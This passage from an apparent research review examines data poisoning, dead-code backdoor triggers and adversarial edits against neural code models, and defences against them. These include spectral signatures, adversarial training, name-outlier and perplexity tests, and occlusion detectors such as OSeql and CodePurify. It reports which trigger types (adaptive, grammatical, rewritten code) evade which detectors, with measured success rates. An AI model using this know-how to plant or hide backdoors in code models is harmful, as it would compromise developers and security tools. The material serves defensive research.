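Yang and colleagues found that AFRAIDOOR's adaptive triggers were much harder to detect than fixed or grammatical dead code. In code summarisation, spectral signatures detected on average 1.42 per cent of the programs poisoned by AFRAIDOOR, 94.71 per cent of those with fixed triggers and 94.97 per cent of those with grammatical ones. In method naming, the figures were 29.81, 89.45 and 74.51 per cent. ONION detected 2.55 per cent of the adaptive triggers in summarisation at 5 per cent poisoning, but around 90 per cent of both kinds of dead code. Li and colleagues measured only 47.1 per cent for their own dead code, so ONION's performance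 evidently depends a great deal on the trigger and the settings.

All three triggers worked almost every time when nobody filtered the data. After filtering, only AFRAIDOOR's success rate stayed high, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the best available defence was inadequate.

### A second look at the settings

That conclusion may have depended on how they configured the defence. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tried 28 configurations of spectral signatures against each of nine attacks. The configurations varied in the number of singular vectors (from 1 to 50), the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of data removed (10 or 15 per cent). The attacks made a code summariser describe any triggered Python function as safe. Without a defence, all nine succeeded 100 per cent of the time.

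The table compares the attack's success rate (%) after the usual defence, with ten singular vectors, and after the best defence found.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned: usual, best | 5% poisoned: usual, best | 10% poisoned: usual, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0, 0 | 98.25, 28.07 | 100, 42.11 |
| Grammatical | 0, 0 | 100, 4.29 | 100, 99.02 |
| Adaptive | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 38.95, 13.68 |

Le and colleagues state that the usual settings were not the best in six of the nine cases, but their figures show an improved success rate in only five. The "best" column is also too optimistic for practical use, because the researchers picked each configuration after seeing how well it worked. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do this.

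Le and colleagues found adaptive triggers the easiest to defeat, even with the usual settings, whereas Yang and colleagues had found them the hardest. Le and colleagues dispute that adaptive triggers are always more dangerous. In a test with 5 per cent poisoning, they removed 15 per cent of the data using the best settings. Poisoned programs then made up about 0.33 per cent of the remaining data for adaptive triggers and 0.17 per cent for fixed ones. Yet the adaptive attack no longer worked at all, while the fixed one still succeeded 28 per cent of the time. A model needs fewer examples to learn a template that never changes, though such a template may also be easier to find.

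The results at 1 per cent seem to contradict Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, who found small amounts of poison harder to remove. The amount of data removed probably explains much of the difference. When 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, removing 10 per cent can eliminate all the poison even if nine in ten deleted programs are clean, whereas at 10 per cent poisoning the same removal succeeds only if nearly every deleted program is poisoned. The extra deletions did little harm on this task, as the summariser's score on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with reference texts, stayed within about one point of the original.

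At 1 per cent poisoning, the average attack success rate after the defence was 10.8 per cent when it used ten or more singular vectors, compared with 97.8 per cent for three or fewer. This fits the calculation above, in which a small poisoned group adds little variance and its direction ranks low. Le and colleagues recommend fewer vectors for higher poisoning rates, but the evidence is weak. The differences at those rates were 6.4 and 1.5 percentage points, well within the reported margins of error.

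An estimate of the poisoning rate would help a defender. Le and colleagues suggest looking for suspiciously high test scores. If the attacker has also poisoned the test data, the model scores higher by producing the attacker's fixed sentence. At 10 per cent poisoning with a fixed trigger, its BLEU score rose from 17.69 to 26.08. At 1 per cent it rose only to 19.50, which a developer might mistake for ordinary improvement.

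The same study found that recall, which most papers report, correlated only weakly with how well a defence worked (0.31). The share of the remaining data that was clean correlated more strongly (0.76), which makes sense because the new model learns from that data. Both measures require knowing which programs are poisoned, so they are useful in tests but not to a defender with unknown data.

A small test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, poisoned 1 per cent of the training data. Using 50 singular vectors instead of ten halved the success rate of grammatical triggers to 50 per cent and of adaptive triggers to 12.5 per cent, but fixed triggers still succeeded every time. All the success rates in this test are multiples of 12.5 per cent, which suggests that it used very few examples.

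### Dead code compared with rewritten code

Ye and colleagues compared their own triggers, which rewrite live code in an unusual style, with fixed dead code and AFRAIDOOR. They tested each at 10 per cent poisoning with four detectors. Of these, activation clustering groups programs by their internal activations, BadActs flags activations outside the normal range, and DAN measures the distance from clean examples in the model's middle layers. The table gives the percentage of poisoned examples that each detector found.

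| Model | Trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | BadActs | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Dead code | 40.00 | 43.60 | 51.63 | 73.21 |
| CodeT5 | AFRAIDOOR | 44.69 | 81.68 | 67.03 | 71.79 |
| CodeT5 | Rewriting | 16.07 | 19.47 | 16.93 | 21.07 |
| StarCoder | Dead code | 100.00 | 23.20 | 62.43 | 62.40 |
| StarCoder | AFRAIDOOR | 99.27 | 43.59 | 45.42 | 45.42 |
| StarCoder | Rewriting | 48.40 | 30.27 | 2.40 | 3.47 |

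Rewriting was generally the hardest to detect, but not always, contrary to what Ye and colleagues claim. On StarCoder, a code model with three billion parameters, spectral signatures detected more of the rewritten programs than of those with dead code. On both models, spectral signatures also detected AFRAIDOOR's triggers about twice as often as dead code, while Yang and colleagues had reported the opposite.

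No detector was reliable for dead code. Activation clustering found every poisoned example on StarCoder with no false alarms, but on CodeT5 it found 40 per cent and wrongly flagged 26 per cent of clean programs. Testing it on only one of these models would have misled a defender about how well it works on the other.

Rewriting code hides the trigger better than inserting dead code, but it gives the model a weaker signal to learn. When Ye and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of the training data for a CodeBERT defect detector, the rewriting attack succeeded on 70.46 per cent of functions and the dead-code attack on 99.78 per cent. At 5 per cent poisoning, the rewriting attack succeeded on 93.17 per cent.

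People were better than the detectors at finding dead code. Ye and colleagues asked two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds to pick out the poisoned programs, and took a majority vote in each group. The groups found 92 and 100 per cent of the programs with dead code, 58 and 75 per cent of those poisoned by AFRAIDOOR, and 42 and 50 per cent of the rewritten ones. In a smaller study by Yang and colleagues, three participants found all the fixed triggers and 88.89 per cent of the grammatical ones, but only 4.45 per cent of AFRAIDOOR's adaptive ones. Checking just a sample took them 44 minutes for the fixed triggers and 126 for the adaptive ones, so reviewing hundreds of thousands of programs this way would be impractical.

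## Adversarial training on inserted code

A poisoned model learns to recognise an inserted line because the line always appears with the attacker's label. A defender can also insert dead code into training programs but keep the true labels. The inserted line then doesn't help predict the label, so the model does best if the line has no effect on its prediction.

A model trained on inserted code can learn to resist the attack in two ways. It might learn to discount dead code in general, which would also protect it against new templates. Or it might learn to disregard only the template in its training data, in which case an attacker could fool it with a different one. Testing the model on the original template can't show which of these it has learned.

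### Two training objectives

Ordinary training looks for the weights *w* that give the lowest total loss *L*(*w*, *x*, *y*) over programs *x* with labels *y*. In data augmentation, the defender makes a randomly altered copy *x′* of each program and adds its loss under the same label:

minimise over *w*: Σ [ *L*(*w*, *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) + *L*(*w*, *xᵢ′*, *yᵢ*) ]

Adversarial training uses the most harmful alteration instead of a random one. If *Q* is the set of edits open to the attacker, the objective is

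minimise over *w*: the average of max over *q* in *Q* of *L*(*w*, *q*(*x*), *y*)

The attacker chooses the inserted code that maximises the loss (the inner maximum), and the defender trains the model to minimise that loss (the outer minimum). If a dead-code template has one blank to fill with any of 15,000 names, augmentation picks a name at random, while adversarial training searches for the name that raises the loss most. In practice, a gradient search only approximates the maximum, so the defender trains against a weaker attacker than the one in the formula.

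Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted this objective from image recognition and had to simplify it to make it computationally feasible. They prepared all the program sketches before training and searched for new names only once per pass through the data for seq2seq, and once every two passes for code2seq. They also chose the edit that raised the loss most over a whole batch of programs, instead of finding the worst edit for each program. Since adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, they kept the unaltered programs in the objective, with a weight of 0.4 against 0.6 for the altered ones.

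### Cancelling a template without ignoring dead code

A toy classifier shows how a model can satisfy either objective without learning anything general. It adds up a weight for each feature of a function and answers "vulnerable" if the total is high enough. A branch on `false` has weight *a*, and an unused declaration has weight *b*. This template contains both:

`if (false) { int total = 0; }`

The template therefore shifts the total by *a* + *b*. If the defender trains on copies with and without the template, under the same labels, the training pushes *a* + *b* towards zero. Both weights could become zero, but *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.8 would work equally well, and training may preserve these weights if each feature is a useful clue in ordinary code. The full template would then have no effect on the total, but `int total;` on its own would still lower it by 0.8, which could be enough to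 make a vulnerable function look safe.

Adding the bare declaration to the training data as a second template would push *b* to zero, which would bring *a* to zero too. Variety in the training edits matters more than the number of altered copies. The same applies to names, because each name in the hole has its own weight. With 150,000 training methods and 15,000 names, random choice would use each name only about ten times per pass, even if every copy contained dead code, and many of those names would already be harmless. A worst-case search concentrates on the names that still shift the prediction.

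Real networks don't simply add up features, but they can cancel the effect of a familiar combination in a similar way.

### Testing with an unseen template

A researcher can tell the two outcomes apart by training on one template and attacking with another. This requires three models: one trained normally, one trained on template A and one trained on template B. The researcher attacks all three with B. If the model trained on A does about as well as the one trained on B, it has learned something that applies to both templates. If it does no better than the normally trained model, training on A did not help against B.

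The test templates must differ in form from the training templates. Training on `int total;` and testing on `int pivot;` shows only whether the model has learned to ignore an unused declaration, whatever the variable is called. A harder test would use a branch that never executes, or a line of borrowed code stored in a string, as in the DIP attack.

The attacker should also run a new search against each retrained model. An insertion tuned to the old weights may fail simply because the weights have changed, even if a new search would quickly find one that works.

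### Eight edits on java-small

The program-sketch study compared four kinds of training. Its "random holes" version of adversarial training still picks the most harmful edit for each batch but fills the hole with a random name. The table gives F1 scores on java-small, one of the study's two Java datasets, with no attack, the most harmful single edit, and five edits in a row. The attacker uses gradients to fill the holes.

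| Model | Training | No attack | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Normal | 37.8 | 23.3 | 11.5 |
| seq2seq | Data augmentation | 38.8 | 27.8 | 23.5 |
| seq2seq | Adversarial, random holes | 40.0 | 27.5 | 21.7 |
| seq2seq | Adversarial, worst-case holes | 40.7 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| code2seq | Normal | 41.4 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| code2seq | Data augmentation | 42.3 | 23.4 | 14.5 |
| code2seq | Adversarial, random holes | 42.3 | 28.1 | 22.4 |
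| code2seq | Adversarial, worst-case holes | 43.6 | 31.6 | 27.3 |

Worst-case training gave the best result in every column. It also raised scores on unattacked programs, where a small loss is more usual. Data augmentation helped seq2seq, but code2seq scored slightly lower under attack than it did with normal training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq is harder to protect because a single edit can change several of the syntax-tree paths the model samples.

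The value of searching for names varied. On the study's other three datasets, worst-case training raised seq2seq's score under a one-edit attack by 15 to 16 points, but training with randomly filled holes raised it by 11 to 13.5, so most of the gain evidently didn't need a gradient. Against a five-edit attack with random names, augmentation was as good as worst-case training for seq2seq on java-small (31.7 against 31.3), though not on the other datasets.

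These scores cover eight kinds of edit, and for each program the attacker uses the one that most harms the model's prediction. For the normally trained code2seq, a print statement did far more harm than the dead branch. A model could gain several points in the table by learning to discount print statements, without resisting dead code any better. The study reports the loss from each kind of edit only for normally trained models.

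The same eight edits appear in training and testing, always in the same form, and the attacker fills holes with the same one-step search that produced the training examples. The five-edit column shows results for longer sequences than the models saw in training, where they met only one edit at a time. Their resistance carried over to these longer sequences, but the study didn't test any unfamiliar edits. The results may also overstate the resistance a little, because the F1 score of one adversarially trained seq2seq model fell from 29.7 to 27.4 when the attacker could try 50 sequences of five edits per program instead of ten.

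### What code2vec learned from DAMP's examples

Yefet and colleagues, who created DAMP, report a much more striking result for dead code alone. They retrained code2vec in several ways and attacked it again. The table shows robustness to non-targeted attacks as a percentage. The original model's F1 score is 100 because they tested only on methods it had named correctly.

| Version of code2vec | F1, no attack | Robustness to renaming | Robustness to an unused declaration |
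|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 6.00 | 22.83 |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80 | 99.33 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59 | 31.07 |
| Trained without variable names | 90.40 | 100 | 100 |
| Vocabulary cut to 10,000 names | 92.66 | 6.56 | 31.13 |

In adversarial training, the model learned from each original method together with an altered version of it, which made training about three times slower. Fine-tuning added a single pass through the data to normal training, using only altered versions.

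Adversarial training stopped almost all dead-code attacks. It was equally effective against targeted attacks, with robustness of at least 99.97 per cent for all ten target labels. For `mergeFrom`, the easiest target, robustness rose from 22.65 to 100 per cent.

Yefet and colleagues trained code2vec on examples from one step of the non-targeted attack, which they define as renaming a variable already in the method. If they followed that definition in training, the model never saw a deliberately inserted declaration until the test, so the test result would not show that it had learned to ignore the template `int ___;`.

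In that case, the result is a modest success on an unseen template. The model would have learned to rely less on any one variable name, which would also help against the unused declaration because the attacker could vary only its name. Relying less on names would give less protection against a dead branch full of borrowed operations and function calls. If the training did include unused declarations, the result shows only that the model can learn a template from its training.

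The model resisted declarations better than renaming, even though it had trained on renaming. Renaming is the stronger attack, partly because it removes a helpful name as well as adding a misleading one.

The test also depended on DAMP's short gradient search. Training can make gradients less informative without removing every harmful name, so a longer search might find more. Testing random names would be a useful check because they need no gradient and had often fooled the original model.

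Fine-tuning did much worse. Robustness to the unused declaration rose by only eight percentage points, while F1 fell by 15. For attacks aimed at the label `run`, robustness fell from 77.63 to 56.64 per cent. The loss of F1 is easy to understand, since the last programs the model trained on were all altered. Yefet and colleagues call the poor performance surprising, and its cause remains unclear.

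The models in the last two rows of the table are limited in what they can learn from names. Hiding all variable names, in both training and use, lowers F1 by about ten points. The researchers describe this model as completely robust by construction, which is true for renaming. But an inserted declaration adds paths to the syntax tree even if its name is hidden, so the prediction could still change. The researchers also cut the vocabulary to 10,000 names to remove rare names with unreliable vectors, but this gave little protection. With 50,000 or 100,000 names, the model was slightly less robust than the original.

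### Eleven edits to vulnerable functions

*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) provides the clearest test of whether training on one edit protects against another. Risse and Böhme trained six pre-trained models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on data altered by one edit and tested them on data altered by another. Earlier studies had found that protection could carry over between attacks, but they had only paired attacks of the same type, such as two ways of choosing new variable names.

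The researchers used 11 edits. One inserted code that never runs. Others renamed or reordered parameters, added comments or white space, moved the function's body into a separate function, or added a new function and a call to it. The eleventh picked one of the other ten at random for each function. They did not search for the most harmful version of each edit, so the test measured sensitivity to harmless changes, not resistance to a determined attacker.

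They used the Devign dataset and VulDeePecker, a collection of C and C++ samples from public databases of known flaws. With unedited code, the models averaged 65.7 per cent accuracy on Devign and an F1 score of 87.2 on VulDeePecker. The table shows the average change from those scores, in points.

| Edits in the data | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test data only | −2.5 | −4.3 |
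| Same edit in training and test data | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Different edits in training and test data | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same edit used in testing recovered most of the lost performance, but training on a different edit recovered none of it on average. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to the specific edits in their training data.

The evidence that training on a different edit makes models perform worse is weaker. On Devign, the extra loss of 0.7 points is about 19 of the 2,700 test functions, although all six models did worse. On VulDeePecker, GraphCodeBERT and another model, VulBERTa, did slightly better after training on a different edit than after normal training.

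The design of the experiment may account for some of the extra loss. Risse and Böhme applied the edit to every training function, whereas augmentation usually adds altered copies and keeps the originals. In the toy classifier, a template present in every function adds the same amount to every total. Training can offset this by moving the threshold, without bringing *a* + *b* to zero. The test functions lack the template, so their totals shift the other way, in addition to any effect of the new edit. Keeping the original functions in the training data would remove this problem and might give a better result.

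Training on a mixture of edits worked better. The researchers altered each training function with an edit drawn at random from nine, and tested on the tenth. Accuracy partly recovered for all six models. This matches the toy classifier, since a model trained on several templates has fewer ways to cancel their effects without ignoring them. But some of the edits are similar. Two insert comments, for example, so a model tested on one had often trained on the other. A stricter test would exclude from training all edits similar to the one being tested.

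Dead code was only one of the 11 edits, and the averages cover every pairing, including dead code with white space and renamed parameters with comments. They show that resistance to one kind of harmless edit doesn't generally extend to another. Testing whether resistance to one kind of dead code extends to another would require several dead-code templates in the same experiment.

Edits that inserted or reordered statements generally did more harm than renaming or changing white space. The effect also varied greatly between models. Adding a new function and a call to it lowered one model's accuracy on Devign by 1.8 points and another's by 18.1.

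A second experiment suggests why harmless edits affect these detectors. Risse and Böhme paired each vulnerable function in Devign with its developers' later fix. Models trained in the normal way classified only 43.4 per cent of these functions correctly, worse than guessing. Training on such pairs raised this to 59.8 per cent. The labels are imperfect, as the researchers found a real flaw in only 68 of the 100 supposedly vulnerable functions they checked by hand. Even so, the detectors evidently base many predictions on features that have little to do with the flaw. Training that cancels the effect of one inserted template still leaves them relying on the other features.

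### Unused bytes in compiled programs

Machine code is a useful comparison because it has no variable names for an attacker to exploit. In *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues (2023) attacked XDA, a neural network that reads a compiled program as a sequence of bytes and marks where each function starts and ends. Security analysts need these boundaries to reverse-engineer software when they don't have the source code.

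The researchers compiled programs with an option that leaves four bytes of padding around each function. They replaced this padding, which normally consists of instructions that do nothing, with byte patterns that XDA had often misread in other programs. In the version used for retraining, the pattern comes after the function returns, so the processor never reaches it.

They then trained XDA on more varied data in two steps, adding first programs with plain padding and then programs with attack patterns. Each step added only 75 files to a training set of about 7,000. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The unattacked programs were ones compiled with protections against hijacking, which had been the hardest to analyse.

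| Training data | Unattacked programs | Known attack patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Without padding | 0.924 | 0.198 |
| With plain padding | 0.935 | 0.338 |
| With plain padding and attack patterns | 0.810 | 0.938 |

Training with plain padding alone raised the score under attack from 0.198 to 0.338, although the training data contained none of the attack patterns. The model may have learned that a function can be followed by bytes that belong to no function. Adding the attack patterns to the training data raised the score under attack far more, but the score on unattacked programs fell by more than a tenth.

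Bundt and colleagues then searched for new patterns that would fool the retrained model. New four-byte patterns reduced its score to 0.488. Patterns of three and eight bytes, lengths the model hadn't trained on, reduced it to 0.427 and 0.430. They found these patterns without much effort and doubt that training on attack patterns is a trustworthy defence.

The first attack had cut the score to 0.198, so if the new searches were equally thorough, retraining still gave some protection against unfamiliar patterns. The score of 0.488 had a standard deviation of 0.317, which suggests that the new patterns badly disrupted the analysis of some programs and barely affected others.

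IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler that isn't based on a neural network, was largely unaffected by the first attack patterns. Tools of its kind follow a program's jumps and calls, so they are less likely to interpret bytes that no path reaches. XDA relies only on the bytes and their surroundings. Adding attack patterns to its training data changes how it responds to those patterns but doesn't give it a way to determine which bytes can run.

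### Retraining on mined patterns

The XDA results also show how much a test can overstate a retrained model's robustness if it uses only adversarial examples made before retraining. This limits the evidence on GraphCodeAttack, which inserts mined code patterns with names filled in by a language model. Nguyen and colleagues retrained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT classifiers on these insertions and compared them with classifiers retrained on examples from ALERT and CARROT, both of which rename variables. They measured how many of the earlier adversarial examples from all three attacks each classifier labelled correctly. The attacks had generated those examples against the original models, so the test doesn't show how well the retrained ones would withstand a new search.

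The researchers call their method adversarial retraining, but for GraphCodeAttack it was closer to data augmentation. They altered each training program with a probability of one half, making up to five random insertions. The inserted patterns came from an attack on the original model, but the researchers did not select the insertions that would most harm the model being trained. For CARROT, they used only examples that had changed the model's prediction or lowered its confidence.

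On authorship attribution, retraining on GraphCodeAttack's dead code and on ALERT's renamed variables improved robustness by similar amounts, and both worked better than retraining on CARROT's examples. On vulnerability and clone detection, the three differed little. Similar overall scores could mean that training on either kind of edit protects against both, but they could equally mean that each classifier resisted the kind it was trained on and did poorly on the other.

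The comparison also rests on little data. The effect sizes for authorship attribution, ignoring their signs, are 0.444, 0.472 and 0.028, or 16/36, 17/36 and 1/36. Comparing six scores with six others, presumably from three attacks on two models, would produce such fractions.

GraphCodeAttack's examples remained hard to defend against on authorship attribution and vulnerability detection. The researchers suggest that the variety of the insertions is the cause, but it can't be the whole reason, because CARROT's examples were also hard to defend against and contain no inserted code. Variety should also help the defender somewhat, because a model that trains on many different insertions has fewer constant features to memorise. Rerunning all three attacks against each retrained classifier would show which effect is stronger.

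## Detecting inserted code in a single program

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and check each program before accepting the classifier's answer. Spectral signatures are computed from many training programs, so they work best when an insertion recurs across them. A check on a single incoming program must rely on something odd in that program, such as a variable name that doesn't fit. The defender can then mask the suspicious part, reject the program or pass it to a person.

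### A name far from its neighbours

Yefet and colleagues also designed a test against DAMP. They reasoned that a name chosen to mislead the model probably has little to do with the other names in the program. The distance between code2vec's vectors for the names can roughly measure how well a name fits.

For each variable *z*, the defender averages the vectors of all the other identifiers and literal values in the program. Call this average ***m***(*z*) and the variable's own vector ***v***(*z*). The distance between them is

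*d*(*z*) = ‖***v***(*z*) − ***m***(*z*)‖

The defender finds the variable with the largest distance. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the defender replaces the name with the "unknown" token and classifies the result. Otherwise the program goes to the classifier unchanged. (The published formula divides by the number of all symbols, including *z*, which makes the average slightly too small. This matters little in a method with many names.)

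Suppose a method contains the variables `array`, `i` and `temp` and the number `1`, and the attacker has added `int hexdigits;`. With invented vectors in two dimensions, the calculation looks like this:

| Symbol | Vector | Average of the others | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `array` | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | 2.24 |
| `i` | (2, 1) | (2.75, 3.25) | 2.37 |
| `temp` | (3, 2) | (2.5, 3) | 1.12 |
| `1` | (2, 3) | not a variable | – |
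| `hexdigits` | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | 5.00 |

With a threshold of 2.7, the defender masks `hexdigits`. If the attacker had instead used `pivot`, with a vector of (3, 4), its distance would be 2.24. No variable's distance would then exceed the threshold, so the program would pass. The test doesn't check whether anything reads the variable.

### Results at a threshold of 2.7

Yefet and colleagues chose the threshold using non-targeted renaming attacks on a separate set of methods. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also masks more legitimate names. At a threshold of 2.7, the model resisted about 75 per cent of these attacks and lost about two points of F1. The table shows code2vec's robustness on the test set, in per cent.

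| Attack | No defence | With the outlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming, non-targeted | 6.00 | 74.35 |
| Unused declaration, non-targeted | 22.83 | 96.73 |
| Unused declaration, target `mergeFrom` | 22.65 | 99.99 |
| Unused declaration, target `run` | 77.63 | 95.76 |
| Unused declaration, target `init` | 87.62 | 91.41 |
| Unused declaration, target `load` | 86.65 | 85.28 |

F1 on unattacked methods fell from 100 to 97.92. Masking every variable without retraining would have made the model fully robust, according to the researchers, but would have lowered F1 to 79.98.

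The test probably works better against unused declarations than against renaming because masking an inserted name leaves all the original names in place, while masking a renamed variable doesn't restore its old name.

The test improved robustness for nine of the ten target labels but slightly reduced it for `load`. Yefet and colleagues don't explain the exception. Names that suggest loading may occur in so many kinds of code that their vectors lie close to those of ordinary names. The small drop could be chance, or the test may sometimes have masked an original variable and left the inserted one.

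All these results assume that the attacker has access to code2vec but doesn't know about the defence. DAMP therefore searched for names that fooled the unprotected model, without excluding distant ones.

The experiment covers only variable names found by search. A fixed declaration such as `int total;` would probably escape detection, because `total` is common in many kinds of code. DIP should also be hard to detect this way, because it names the new variable after an existing one and stores the borrowed code as a string literal, which the test never masks.

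### Lines that a language model finds improbable

A language model of code gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a whole text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens) )

where *t* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. An inserted line that doesn't suit its surroundings should raise the perplexity.

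The perplexity of a whole program is a weak signal of inserted code, because it varies between programs for many other reasons. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested it on poisoned data for code completion. Removing the 2 per cent of samples with the highest perplexity caught at most about 3.18 per cent of the poisoned ones, whereas random removal would have caught 2 per cent.

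ONION, which deletes one word at a time, has a different problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, applied it to a C function containing this line:

`if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");`

Deleting any single token from the inserted line made the function less predictable, presumably because it left a broken statement. Deleting ordinary tokens such as `static` made the function more predictable, so ONION flagged those instead. The researchers' own method, KillBadCode, avoids many such errors by adding up each token's effect over a whole dataset, which isn't possible with a single program.

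Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, delete whole lines instead. Their method, DePA, is meant for cleaning training data but examines each program separately. Let *Pⱼ* be the perplexity of the program without line *j*. For a program with *n* lines, the score of line *i* is the average of *Pⱼ* over all the other lines:

score(*i*) = (Σ *Pⱼ* − *Pᵢ*) / (*n* − 1)

The sum is the same for every line, so a line scores high when *Pᵢ* is low, which means the program becomes more predictable without that line. DePA flags any line that scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the program's mean.

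A threshold set relative to the rest of the program can flag a line even when no code has been inserted. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 7 per cent of lines would exceed the threshold. Programs in two of the four datasets that Tsai and colleagues used average roughly eight lines, and a clean program of that length would then have about a 40 per cent chance of a false alarm.

With 5 per cent of programs poisoned, DePA's average F1 was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it caught every poisoned program, only about 16 per cent of the programs it flagged were poisoned. ONION scored 0.09 with a small language model, about the same as flagging every program. DePA was better at ranking programs, scoring a poisoned program higher than a clean one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Raising the threshold to 1.9 standard deviations increased F1 to 0.45,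 a large improvement over the default, which Tsai and colleagues call "comparable".

DePA detected fixed and randomly generated triggers about equally well. On one dataset, its F1 was 0.28 and 0.29 for two fixed triggers, and 0.27 and 0.25 for random triggers generated from two grammars. This makes sense because DePA looks at one program at a time, so it gains nothing when the same trigger appears in many programs.

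The paper didn't test the other kinds of insertion. A name found by search, such as `upperhexdigits`, should be improbable in a sorting method, though a single odd name might not raise the perplexity much. A line that a language model wrote to fit its surroundings should be the hardest to detect, because another language model would probably also assign it low perplexity. The lines DIP inserts may be easier to detect because they come from unrelated programs.

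### Hiding one line at a time

Another check is to hide each line in turn and rerun the classifier. If one inserted line is responsible for the label, hiding it should change the prediction, while hiding any other line should usually have little effect.

Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, built a detector called OSeql on this idea. It works as follows:

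1. Delete each line in turn and record the model's label and probability.
2. Look for probabilities far outside the usual range, for example more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles.
3. Discard any outlier that leaves the label unchanged.
4. Report the line whose removal changes the probability most, and have a person check whether it is dead code.

In one example, the trigger `int capacity = 5333;` made a poisoned CodeBERT detector classify a vulnerable function as safe. The trigger was the only line in the function that produced an outlier when OSeql removed it.

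Hussain and colleagues tested OSeql on models poisoned with one-line dead-code triggers, such as unused declarations. It detected nearly all the triggered programs, partly because the test included only those that had fooled the model and whose original versions the model had labelled correctly. Removing the trigger was therefore certain to change the label, and detection depended only on whether that change stood out as an outlier.

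OSeql also raised many false alarms, flagging about 55 per cent of clean programs in defect detection and 75 per cent in clone detection. In defect detection, 39 per cent of the false alarms were lines containing only a curly brace, whose removal breaks the syntax. Ignoring these lines cut the false alarm rate for CodeBERT from 59 to 27 per cent with the interquartile test. Borderline predictions can't explain all the remaining errors, because the clone detectors were about 95 to 97 per cent accurate on clean data and still produced more false alarms than the defect detectors.

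*CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried to reduce this problem by masking each identifier and each complete statement in turn, and measuring how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. One element should account for most of the change in a triggered program, while many elements should each contribute a little in a clean one. CodePurify measures how widely the change is spread using entropy, which is low when the change is concentrated in one element. If the entropy is below a threshold, CodeBERT writes a replacement for the most influential element, and the classifier labels the new version.

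The published entropy formula can't be exactly the one the researchers used. It applies an exponential to changes between 0 and 1, so no element can receive more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. The entropy of a program with two or more elements therefore never falls below about 0.58, yet the recommended threshold is 0.1. Their code presumably scales the values differently.

Mu and colleagues compared several defences on models with 5 per cent of their training data poisoned. The table shows the percentage of triggered programs that still received the attacker's label. Without a defence, this figure was 100 per cent in every row.

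| Task and model | Trigger | ONION | OSeql | CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | Fixed | 72.27 | 54.18 | 36.33 |
| Defects, CodeBERT | Grammatical | 74.90 | 52.59 | 36.65 |
| Defects, CodeT5 | Fixed | 54.74 | 69.08 | 2.95 |
| Defects, CodeT5 | Grammatical | 64.22 | 74.74 | 2.23 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | Fixed | 99.70 | 74.49 | 12.87 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | Grammatical | 96.91 | 9.71 | 11.59 |
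| Clones, CodeT5 | Fixed | 96.69 | 76.00 | 16.55 |
| Clones, CodeT5 | Grammatical | 97.07 | 17.46 | 19.86 |

CodePurify did about equally well against both kinds of trigger. OSeql did much worse than its own paper reported, possibly because it deletes only one line at a time and some triggers span several. The paper doesn't explain why grammatical triggers were so much easier for OSeql in clone detection.

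The defect detection figures are hard to interpret. The CodeBERT detector misses some vulnerable functions even without a trigger, so part of the remaining 36 per cent may be ordinary errors. The CodeT5 detector classified only 60 per cent of clean functions correctly, yet after purification it flagged 97 per cent of vulnerable functions. The replacement code may itself have made the model more likely to predict "vulnerable".

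CodePurify only slightly reduced the models' accuracy on clean programs. In defect detection, accuracy fell from 62.52 to 62.29 per cent with CodeBERT and from 60.54 to 59.56 per cent with CodeT5. OSeql reduced it to 57.99 and 52.27 per cent respectively.

These experiments all used poisoned models, but part of the reasoning also applies to attacks on ordinary ones. If a single inserted line changes a correct prediction, deleting it restores the original program and therefore the original label, whether the line is a fixed template, contains a name found by search or comes from a language model. But the change may not stand out, because deleting other lines can also change an ordinary model's output. An attack like Strike, which can add lines to several parts of a program, may leave no single line whose removal restores the label.

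### A detector trained on embeddings

An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of code inside a model. The outlier test compares the embeddings of individual names, but a defender can also train a second classifier to recognise altered programs from the embedding of the whole program. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) does this with CodeGarrison, a neural network that combines embeddings from code2vec, CodeBERT and FastText, a word-embedding model.

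The paper's "poisoned" samples are mostly what other researchers call adversarial examples. Ghannoum and Ghafari generated them with DAMP, MHM, ALERT and CodeFooler, their adaptation of an attack on ordinary text. The paper doesn't describe an attacker planting a label or trigger for a model to learn.

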